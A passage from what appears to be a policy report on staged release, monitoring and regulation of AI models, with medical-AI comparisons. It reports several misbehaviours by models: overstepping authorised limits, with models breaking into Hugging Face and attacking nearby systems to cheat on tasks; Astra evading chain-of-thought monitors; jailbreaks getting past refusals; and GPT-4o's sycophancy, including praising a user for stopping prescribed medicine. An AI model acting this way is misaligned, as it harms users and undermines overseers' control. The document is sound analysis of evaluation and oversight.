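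A company should therefore count the people who can use a model, not just the organisations that have signed an agreement. It should also plan for a leak at every stage after the first. Because Anthropic ran the model as an online service, it could in principle find the intruders and shut them out, which would have been impossible if they had copied the model itself. Lindner concluded that if a random chat group could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence, but a foreign intelligence service would certainly try harder than the chat group, and would hide its access rather than send screenshots to a reporter.

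### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has a High and a Critical level for cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working exploits without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI also told the White House that it planned to delay Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

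The model was on sale less than four weeks later. OpenAI described the steps in between in three more posts: *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), *Path to Astra* (2026) and *Safety overview* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Tests | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Pause internal work on Astra that falls short of stricter controls | Internal tests of coding and cybersecurity; expert assessments | Isolated test environments; limited access to networks and tools; monitoring wherever Astra acts as an agent |
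| 18 August | Announce that some training had stopped for two weeks; keep the largest run on hold | Smaller training runs to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards | Stronger separation from the internet; automatic alerts to staff |
| 28 August | Restart the largest run | Checks against higher standards for the training environment | The new security requirements |
| 1 September | Designate Astra as Critical; judge it fit for release | Attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system; attempts to trick Astra into helping attackers; tests of whether it oversteps its task | Training to refuse harmful requests; stricter treatment of suspicious accounts; advanced cyber work for a small group of testers only |
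| 3 September | Begin the release | Further attempts to break the safeguards; a simulation with over 54,000 internal coding tasks | Monitoring of all customers' work in which Astra uses tools |

The pause concerned reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Fortune (2026) describes it as the first time that OpenAI had paused parts of development over safety. Eleven days after the initial warning, a significant amount of research on Astra was still on hold until security was tightened, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing as the work it monitors. Staff also have a proper stopping rule, one that covers uncertain cases. They are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert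 of the most serious kind is false.

OpenAI first gave Astra an existing test of writing exploits, on which the model scored 100%. The company worried that the answers were in the training data, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two unknown flaws that it had discovered while working on the test. OpenAI decided the designation based on these results and the experts' attacks on a browser and an operating system.

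OpenAI based its release decision on tests of the safeguards. Testers asked for forbidden help with attacks using *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set up a test based on the Hugging Face incident, with very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking nearby systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. The strength of Astra's result depends on the number of tests. If there were 100, its true rate could still be 3%. OpenAI had also focused on this kind of behaviour in Astra's training, so the test was closer to what the model had been trained on than a customer's network would be.

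Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is an important step backwards. Much of OpenAI's monitoring relies on the model's *chain of thought*, the working it writes out before it answers. Astra has more control over this text and puts less incriminating material in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI replies that these results come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to hide, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. This seems a fair defence of releasing Astra. But monitoring is one of the main safeguards in the table, and OpenAI's announcements set no limit on how far it may weaken before a release has to wait. Each new model could be a little harder to monitor and still look acceptable compared with the previous one.

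OpenAI staged access to the model and, separately, to its advanced cybersecurity capabilities. On 3 September it released the model to a limited set of organisations, and said that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would get access in the following days. A small group of testers got the cybersecurity capabilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to other defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else uses the same model with stricter refusals. This is an improvement on an all-or-nothing release, although it relies heavily on the refusals working.

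The criteria also widened, but only before the release. OpenAI first asked how dangerous Astra could be, then whether the safeguards would hold against attackers and whether the model would stay within its task. These announcements include no new questions for the steps after 3 September. A few days between one group of customers and the next is long enough to find a crash or many false alarms, and OpenAI did warn that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. But it is too short to find out whether customers do better work with Astra or how using it affects their skills.

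### The release that did not happen

OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October 2026. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the release. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised Astra for this same quality. The two models share a name and presumably much of their training, so the case is a good reason not to treat one version's results as evidence about the next. It also shows that testing can stop a release. If a company has released every model it tested, outsiders can't tell whether all the models were safe or the tests were too easy.

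Rejecting a product is still easiest before launch, because customers don't lose anything they already use. The public doesn't know the pass mark or how badly GPT-6.1 Astra missed it, so outsiders can't judge whether a later version has been fixed or the company has become more willing to accept the fault.

### Trusted users and attackers

Suppose a company gives a model to 1,000 vetted security professionals for six months, and none of them uses it for a crime. By the rule of three, the rate of criminal use among such people is probably below 0.3%. The company can't infer the rate among everyone else from this, because it chose these people for being unlikely to commit crimes. Making the group ten times larger would not help if the vetting stayed the same.

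The trusted users also don't test the safeguards. Security professionals need the model to do things that look like attacks, such as breaking into their own employer's network, so companies relax the blocks for them. The public gets the model with the blocks switched on, and six months of use without them gives companies almost no evidence about whether a hostile person can get round them.

An attacker can also keep trying. If a model refuses 91.5% of jailbreak attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who makes ten has about a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. This calculation exaggerates the danger from any one person, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has further defences behind the refusals, including closer monitoring of suspicious accounts. However, attackers can share what they find.

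Hired attackers can fill part of this gap. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also planned to introduce its new safeguards with a less dangerous Claude Opus model, so that it could improve them where a failure would do less harm. This is sensible because a model on general release attracts real attackers, which a limited stage cannot do. However, the best attackers may ignore the weaker model and save their methods for the stronger one.

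The companies' main reply is that the early stage gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers can use the model to find them. Drug trials have no equivalent, since waiting for a new drug doesn't make a patient less vulnerable to its side effects. If a partner repairs a software flaw during the early stage, nobody can exploit it after the wider release, however weak the model's safeguards are by then. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

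This argument is strong and seems right for software. How much staged release achieves depends on whether defenders can repair flaws before attackers obtain similar models. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months. If the confirmation rate held, Mythos Preview had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source projects. Anthropic had reported about 530 in the three months since it began using the model internally. At that pace, reporting all of them would take about 21 months, and the last ones would still need repair. The pace will probably rise, since reviewers had already confirmed another 827 flaws that were waiting to be reported. But by August, OpenAI's Astra could already find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems.

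A repair also protects only the people who install it. Until they do, it can help attackers, who compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview can also turn such known flaws into exploits. The head start is also unevenly shared. About 200 organisations had access after the June expansion, while Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need such tools. The largest companies were among the first to get them. Lindner worries most about small firms, which may be unable to keep up with either the attacks or the repairs.

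The argument is also much weaker outside software. Anthropic expects that other abilities useful to both attackers and defenders will need the same kind of decision. A software company can fix a flaw in two weeks and send the fix to a billion devices. If a model made it much easier to produce a dangerous virus, early access might help researchers design a vaccine, but they would still have to test it on people in phases, which takes longer than the few months' lead these companies have had over one another.

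## Long-term use, updates and withdrawal

Therabot had the longest follow-up of the three health tools, at eight weeks, and OpenAI planned to wait only days between one group of Astra customers and the next. Some effects take much longer to appear, as the extra heart attacks in the Vioxx trial did. People may come to depend on a system, lose a skill they no longer practise, or change when they see a doctor. Those still using it after a year may differ from those who tried it first, and its answers may become less accurate as patients and treatments change. By then the developer has usually changed the model too, so the evidence from the early stages may come from a version that nobody uses.

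### Chatbots and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

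Participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks, but they also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so both changes could be due to holidays or the season, and comparisons between groups are more informative. People who used either voice ended a little less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those free to choose their topics, but less dependent. The differences were small. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, the coefficients for the two voices were −0.04 and −0.03. The estimates also adjust for how long people talked. Since the voices led people to talk longer, the adjusted comparison loses some of randomisation's protection against bias.

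Participants who talked with a chatbot longest each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. This is the result most relevant to long-term harm, but it is weak evidence that chatbots cause it, because participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose marriage was ending during the trial, for example, may have talked more because she was lonely. Use also averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, with a high of 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend whole evenings with a chatbot.

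*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a smaller trial that did include a comparison group. Researchers assigned 183 people to either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. They found no overall difference in loneliness or relationships between the groups. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. These results are reassuring about three weeks of use, although a trial of this size could miss a modest effect.

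The longest of these studies lasted a year but was not randomised. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. By then 108 had stopped using it. Among the other 331, the number who described their use in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Those who had used it most intensively at the start were the most likely to stay, so a company that surveys only its current users will misjudge how the service affected everyone who started using it.

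People who kept using chatbots intensively reported lower well-being after a year, even after adjustment for their initial well-being, and they spent less time with others in person. The link between chatbot use and lower well-being through reduced time with others was very small. Chatbot use one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, which in turn was associated with about 0.02 standard deviations lower well-being. Because these figures are averages, a few people could still be doing very badly.

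Zhang and colleagues measured time with people only in the second survey, together with the final measures of chatbot use and well-being, so they can't tell whether the chatbots replaced friends or whether people who had lost friends turned to chatbots. They also lost 63% of the original participants, who may have fared better or worse than those who stayed.

A company could get stronger evidence without taking a chatbot away from anyone. It could, for example, give a random tenth of its users a version that suggests stopping after half an hour, and compare their social lives with other users' a year later.

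### Doctors who had grown used to AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) asked whether doctors who had grown used to this help found fewer adenomas without it.

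One study covered 19 doctors at four Polish clinics who had each performed over 2,000 colonoscopies. The clinics introduced AI in late 2021, and from then on they used it or not depending on the date of the examination. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 examinations done without AI (22.4%). This is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5.

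Even with the AI on, the detection rate after its introduction was 25.3%. A researcher who looked only at this later period would conclude that AI raises detection by about three points. Compared with the period before, detection with AI was about three points lower, though that difference could be due to chance. If the loss of skill is real, a randomised trial can overstate a tool's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose skills the tool has already weakened. The symptom chatbot's developers could face the same problem in stage 3, so they should record how well nurses do before any of them use the chatbot.

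The loss of skill may not be real, however. The clinics performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, compared with 795 before, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggests that the extra workload could explain the fall in detection (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The low detection rate with AI supports this suspicion. Earlier trials had found that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points, but these doctors found adenomas less often with AI than they used to without it, so something else may have changed as well. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but not for the doctors' fatigue.

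*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill in this way. A Norwegian trial has since tested the question differently, following 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025 (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). They worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp (a growth in the bowel) at least 5 mm across.

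| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group had reliably changed between the first period and the last, but this doesn't rule out a decline. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error would still allow a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had well over a year of extra practice by the last period, which could hide a loss, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in that period.

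Both studies could also be right. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegians no longer had it at all. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may lose some skill while they use AI and regain that skill once the AI is gone. A temporary loss would be much better than a permanent one, but it would still be a problem whenever the AI broke down during a working week. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not fall, although the doctors' growing experience could again have masked a loss of skill.

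### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Fang and colleagues published their trial of GPT-4o in March 2025. A month later, OpenAI noticeably changed the model's personality, when about half a billion people were using ChatGPT each week.

The update had been through OpenAI's usual checks. Engineers ran standard tests of mathematics, coding and conversation, and safety tests for harmful answers. Experienced staff also tested the model by talking to it. A small share of users then received it in a randomised comparison with the old version. The test scores were good, and these users seemed to like the update. Some of the expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Its managers released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' unease.

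OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users soon posted examples of the model praising bad ideas and encouraging anger or impulsive plans. In one widely shared exchange, it congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking prescribed medicine. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation. This quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday OpenAI began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

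In its account of 2 May, OpenAI traced the fault mainly to training. It had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training signal, which probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The comparison with real users couldn't catch this because people tend to like flattery. Running the comparison on ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

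OpenAI then changed its release process. It said it would block a release over problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, even if other measurements looked good. It planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers who talk to the model, offer some early versions to volunteers, and announce even subtle updates. Its tests had not kept up with changes in how people used ChatGPT. The company acknowledged that people were asking it for deeply personal advice much more often than a year earlier.

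The new sycophancy tests will help against this fault. Letting testers block a release based on their judgement is more useful, because the next fault will probably also be one that nobody has written a test for.

### Which changes should send a system back

A developer may change an AI model, its instructions and the databases it searches several times a year, whereas a drug sold ten years after its trial contains the same molecule that the researchers tested. Under the traditional US rules for medical devices, a manufacturer needs a new FDA review for any significant change, a requirement that suits hip implants better than frequently updated software.

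In December 2022 Congress gave manufacturers another route, the *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer submits the plan with its device, and if the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without a new application. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan should contain a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

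*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) describes how an update under such a plan might work. A hospital uses a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Three months after launch, the model's risk estimates for patients aged 70 and over become unreliable. The hospital turns off the alerts for that group, and staff find that a change in routine has altered when data reach the model. Engineers adjust the estimates, check that the adjustment falls within the plan, and test the new version for fairness. They run it silently for seven days before turning the alerts back on. A week is long enough to see whether the outputs look stable but too short to count deaths within 30 days, the outcome used in the paper's example trials.

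A change control plan works only if its protocol contains the right tests. OpenAI could have listed "train on users' ratings" as a planned change to GPT-4o, and the update would have passed, because OpenAI didn't test for flattery.

Rosenthal and colleagues went further in 2025 and proposed *dynamic deployment*, in which researchers evaluate the model, its interface and its users as one system. They let the system keep adapting during the trial and monitor it continuously. The argument for this approach is strong for language models, because their users and instructions change anyway, and a product kept fixed for a two-year trial may be obsolete by the time the trial produces a clear result.

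If a system changes a dozen times during a trial, a favourable average can hide one harmful version. Feedback used to improve the system also can't serve as an independent test of the improvement, as with the repaired kidney model in Toronto. Continuous adaptation therefore looks reasonable for the wording of a reminder, where feedback arrives before anyone gets hurt, but much less reasonable for advice on chest pain.

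Fosset and colleagues describe a more controlled way to test a changing system, the *adaptive platform trial*. Each new version enters the trial as a separate group, and researchers drop old versions under rules fixed in advance. They compare patients who get version 3 with other patients treated in the same months, so a mild flu season can't make version 3 look better than it is. Fosset and colleagues designed their framework for models that predict risks, and think it is necessary but not sufficient for language models, which can answer the same question differently each time.

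Saini and colleagues would send every major update back to an earlier stage, which leaves open what counts as major. The amount of new code is a poor guide, since a different image format was enough to ruin the kidney model's predictions. It is more useful to ask which earlier finding the change puts in doubt. For the symptom chatbot, the answers might look like this:

| Change | Finding in doubt | What the company does |
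|---|---|---|
| A corrected phone number in a fixed message | None | Runs an automatic check and carries on |
| A different threshold for urgent advice, within limits set in advance | Rates of missed emergencies and needless visits | Runs a silent trial, then resumes the current stage |
| A new language model from the supplier | Safety and users' understanding of the advice | Runs a silent trial, then returns to stage 1 |
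| Training on users' ratings | Whether the chatbot gives unwelcome advice when it should | Returns to stage 1 with cases in which the right advice is unwelcome |
| Use by children | Everything, for children | Starts children at stage 1; adults carry on |
| Permission to renew prescriptions | Safety of the new action | Starts that function at stage 1 |
| New national guidance on chest pain | Which advice is correct | Suspends advice on chest pain and repeats the written cases and the silent trial |

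The company can't repeat the full two-year sequence every time its supplier releases a model. It can return to stage 1 and keep that stage short if the results match the earlier ones. It can then give the new version to half of its users and keep the rest on the old one, which takes less work than another comparison with the phone line.

Small declines also add up. Suppose the company accepts an update whenever the new version gives the right advice at most one percentage point less often than the previous version. After ten updates, the system could be ten points worse without failing a test. The company should compare each update with the version that passed the controlled comparison as well as with the version it would replace.

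### Monitoring after release

A system can also get worse when nobody changes it. Fosset and colleagues distinguish *performance monitoring*, which tracks technical measures such as accuracy, the number of alerts and differences between groups of patients, from *clinical impact monitoring*, which tracks patient outcomes such as deaths and length of hospital stay. A model can stay accurate after doctors have stopped acting on its alerts, and only clinical impact monitoring would then show that the benefit had gone. But clinical impact monitoring often reveals problems late, and without a comparison group it can't show what caused the change.

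A single overall score is not enough to monitor a model's performance. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reviews 18 studies. In one, a model still ranked patients well by risk after its risk estimates had become wrong. If a model assigns a 40% risk to patients whose true risk is 20%, and 20% to those whose true risk is 10%, the order is correct but doctors will treat too many people. In another study, the patient data changed in clinically important ways but the overall score barely changed.

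In the more useful methods in the review, people look for causes. One team had colleagues judge disputed scans and traced some of the variation in false alarms to the make of scanner. Another had consultants read scans a second time, tracked patients who came back, and compared software versions. A third monitored whether images reached the software. Only a few of the 18 studies followed a system in live use, mostly in rich countries and often in radiology, so hospitals have little evidence about which methods work best.

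Staff behaviour can be just as hard to interpret. If doctors rarely edit an AI's draft letters, the drafts may be excellent or the doctors may have stopped reading them. In *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) mention a study in which AI and human staff extracted quality measures from hospital records. The humans were wrong in nearly half of the disagreements. Someone therefore has to check who was right before counting a disagreement as an AI error.

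A successful system can look as if it is failing. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate. Without help, 40 of those 100 would deteriorate, and so would 18 of the other 900. Nurses act on the alerts and prevent 30 of the 40 cases. The share of flagged patients who deteriorate falls from 40% to 10%, and the share of deteriorating patients whom the model had flagged falls from 69% to 36%. The model appears to have become much less accurate, although the number of patients who deteriorate has fallen from 58 to 28. If engineers retrain the model on these records, it may learn that such patients are at low risk and stop flagging them, so nurses would no longer get the alerts that helped them prevent those 30 cases.

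Someone who sees only the dashboard can't tell this success from a real decline. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend randomisation where possible. Otherwise, hospitals can introduce the system at different times, or compare patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it. If a score of 70 triggers an alert, patients who score 69 and 71 should be almost equally ill, so a clear difference in their outcomes probably comes from the alert.

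### When a warning should lead to a new trial

Fosset and colleagues propose rules for deciding how to respond to a warning. A team first checks whether the signal has crossed a threshold set in advance. If it hasn't, monitoring continues. If it has, the hospital pauses the model or returns to an earlier version for the affected patients, and then the team decides what it needs to find out:

- If staff may not have followed the agreed procedure, the team audits the procedure.
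- If accuracy has fallen in a way that could affect patients, the team repairs the model and runs a trial that measures both its accuracy and patients' outcomes. This could be a stepped-wedge trial.
- If the model has failed badly or medicine itself has changed, the hospital stops using it until a full trial has tested whether it still helps.

Medical definitions can change after a model is trained. In 2016, new international guidelines redefined sepsis, and models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one, even though their developers had not altered them.

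Pausing before investigating is sensible, but a hospital that turns off alerts for everyone over 70 also loses the correct ones. The death in Penda's silent group shows that a patient can die after a warning is hidden. Nobody has yet shown that these rules improve patients' outcomes. The oversight team would also need a clinician, a data scientist, a statistician, a regulatory specialist and a patient or community representative, which many small hospitals couldn't provide.

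The third rule gives hospitals a reason to understate failures. A full trial typically takes at least a year, so a hospital may lose the tool for good if it admits to a major failure, but can keep it by calling the same failure minor. Setting thresholds in advance makes this harder to do. Someone also has to make sure that the trial finishes, since many required studies of approved drugs run late.

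### What cannot be undone

OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update in a day because it ran the model on its own computers. A developer that publishes a model's *weights* (its parameters) cannot withdraw the model this way, and people with copies can also remove its safeguards by further training.

Developers should therefore publish the weights last, after a long period of offering the model only through their own service. That period shows only how people behave while the safeguards are in place. Before publishing, developers should also test a copy from which their own staff have tried to remove the safeguards, because someone else will try soon after the release.

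Even if a company shuts intruders out of a hosted model, as Anthropic could with Mythos Preview, it can't take back an exploit the model has already written for them. The damage depends largely on how long the intruders go unnoticed. If the company keeps detailed logs, it can at least warn the owners of the affected software.

Habits are harder to classify, because some of them reverse. Roughly a quarter of the Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues recontacted had stopped using it on their own, and the Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss of skill after the AI was removed. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, and some described losing a companion. OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. The dependence scale that Fang and colleagues used covers distress at being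 separated from the chatbot. A company could ask users about this distress before it withdraws a model, then give the most attached users more notice and other sources of support.

Skills that people never learned are a bigger problem than skills they have let slip, because people can't recover an ability they never had. If the symptom chatbot has handled most calls for ten years, many nurses will never have judged over the phone whether a headache is an emergency. A health service could keep part of its phone line staffed by nurses and have new nurses work there for a few months. It would have to pay for this every year, and the expense would become harder to defend the longer the chatbot went without a serious failure.

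## Who decides when access widens

OpenAI judged its own product when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A drug company can also abandon a drug, but only a regulator can approve one. In June 2026 the US government intervened in the release of several frontier models, although no law clearly gave it a regulator's powers over them.

### What a veto does to testing

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines *approval regulation* as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. The regulator needs test results so that it doesn't have to guess, and the power to refuse a product so that the firm can't ignore bad results.

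The veto changes how much testing is worth to the company. Suppose the company thinks there is an 80% chance that its symptom chatbot is safe. A safe chatbot would earn £10 million. A dangerous one would cost the company £5 million in lawsuits and do another £60 million of harm to patients, which the company would not pay for. A £2 million trial would settle whether the chatbot is safe.

If the company decides when access widens, it expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = £7 million by releasing the chatbot immediately and 0.8 × 10 − 2 = £6 million by testing first, so it skips the trial. If a regulator will refuse an untested chatbot, the company gains nothing by skipping the trial, so it tests first. The regulator's veto costs the company £1 million and spares patients an expected £12 million of harm.

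The same veto can also keep a good product off the market. If the trial cost £9 million, the company would expect to lose £1 million by testing, so it would drop a chatbot that was probably safe. Carpenter and Ezell likewise attribute most of the cost of drug approval to the experiments and little to the regulator's decision.

They also describe a slower effect. Drug companies earn more from their newest products than from old ones, so even a profitable company needs the regulator's goodwill for whatever it plans to sell next. This effect would probably be stronger for frontier AI companies, which release several models a year.

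Speed is a large advantage of letting developers control access to their own systems. When an update made GPT-4o too flattering, OpenAI returned users to the earlier version in about a day. No agency could have investigated the problem and ordered a withdrawal that quickly. But the company that knows most about a product may also have the most to lose from a warning, as Merck did with Vioxx. A developer should therefore be able to stop or narrow a release alone, but need somebody else's agreement to widen it.

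### How well frontier AI fits the drug model

Drug approval depends on several facts about the drug industry, and Carpenter and Ezell ask whether they also hold for frontier AI.

A regulator needs an identifiable product to approve. The FDA can combine evidence from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. But developers and their customers can alter an AI model by training it further or connecting it to new tools, and each change may alter the risk. The regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product. A rejected model is also more dangerous than a rejected drug, which usually goes unused. Thieves could copy the model and use it, so the regulator might have to approve the training as well as the release.

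The regulator also has to know which firms to watch. This is fairly easy for frontier AI because few companies can afford to train a frontier model, though cheaper methods could increase their number. The organisation that deploys a model is often not the one that built it. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records may change the risks without having the staff or the inside information to test them.

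Measuring the risks is harder. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, so they know what to look for, and trials produce enough cases to calculate a rate. For the worst harms from AI there may be no past cases, and testers mostly try scenarios that somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell point out that financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis had the same weakness, because they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. The risks of some AI systems can still be measured. A company can count missed emergencies among users of a medical chatbot much as Merck could count heart attacks. Approval therefore suits a product with one purpose much better than a model that people can use for almost anything.

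Officials must be able to see that tests have taken place. A company can hardly hide a drug trial, which involves hospitals, outside doctors and public registers, but an AI company can test a model on its own computers and keep quiet about a bad result. Close supervision of private firms is possible but takes many people. US agencies, for example, employed over 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022. Even the FDA struggles to get tests done once a drug is on sale. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies of drugs it approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed only 26.

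Whoever decides when access widens also needs to see what is being developed, because a company can use a model internally without releasing it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a check at public release would have come too late. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre, so the firms that supply the computing power could report it, but one country can't easily police training in another.

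Carpenter and Ezell regard enforcement and measurement as the greatest obstacles, but they don't conclude that approval is impossible. US drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and regulators could learn from lighter rules first, such as a duty to report incidents. They answer the worry that strict rules in one country send companies elsewhere by pointing out that European drug regulation was long weaker than American regulation but eventually moved towards the stricter system. They acknowledge that if regulators learn slowly, a sufficiently severe disaster may leave no chance to apply the lesson.

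### Two cases for approval

Stein and Dunlop had already argued for approval in *Safe before Sale* (2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. They would put the burden of proof on the developer, so if nobody can measure a risk well, the developer has to find a way or wait. They would also continue scrutiny throughout a model's life, charge the industry fees to pay for it, and consider requiring approval for firms that build products on a model.

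Placing the burden of proof on developers makes them wait to widen access until they satisfy the regulator, but it doesn't establish what evidence is enough. The requirement amounts to a ban if no test could satisfy the regulator, but if the regulator accepts whatever tests exist, its certificate may mean very little.

*Certified Safe* (2024) gives more detail about the procedure. It borrows from the way the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft, and it would cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power:

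1. Before training, the developer applies for permission. It describes the model, the timetable, the abilities it expects and its security measures.
2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides agree on a list of requirements for release and an experiment to test each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document that sets the conditions of use and the safety measures that must continue.

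The scheme deals well with two of the conditions, because the regulator certifies a specific model under specific conditions and can see its development from the start. *Certified Safe* points to the record of US commercial aviation, which had two deaths between 2010 and 2024 despite more than ten million flights a year. Aircraft inspectors know what load a wing has to bear, but for AI, *Certified Safe* lists a complete set of requirements, and reliable experiments to test them, among the challenges that remain. Carpenter and Ezell describe the same measurement problems. The scheme sets out how a regulator could run a checkpoint before access widens, but not yet which results a model should need to pass it.

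### The US government steps in

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). Under the framework, a developer could submit a model for evaluation, and a classified test of its hacking ability would determine whether it was a "covered frontier model". If it was, the developer would give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

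Trump's AI executive order followed the limited release of Mythos Preview. Officials wanted to find threats such as cyberattacks and military misuse before companies released similar models widely. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch. They could, however, help choose the trusted partners, and the order set no criteria for the choice. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use this discretion against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

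Ten days later, the government used a licence requirement to block two models. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to provide Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, after 18 days.

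The government cited national security. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The legal basis was also doubtful. The government relied on export law, but a foreigner who uses a model on an American server doesn't take the software out of the country. One of Anthropic's customers sued. The Pentagon had been in open conflict with Anthropic since March, so some people would see the order as retaliation. Rasser argues that whatever the motive, and even if the technical case was sound, the government had no trusted process for checking one company's claim about another's product.

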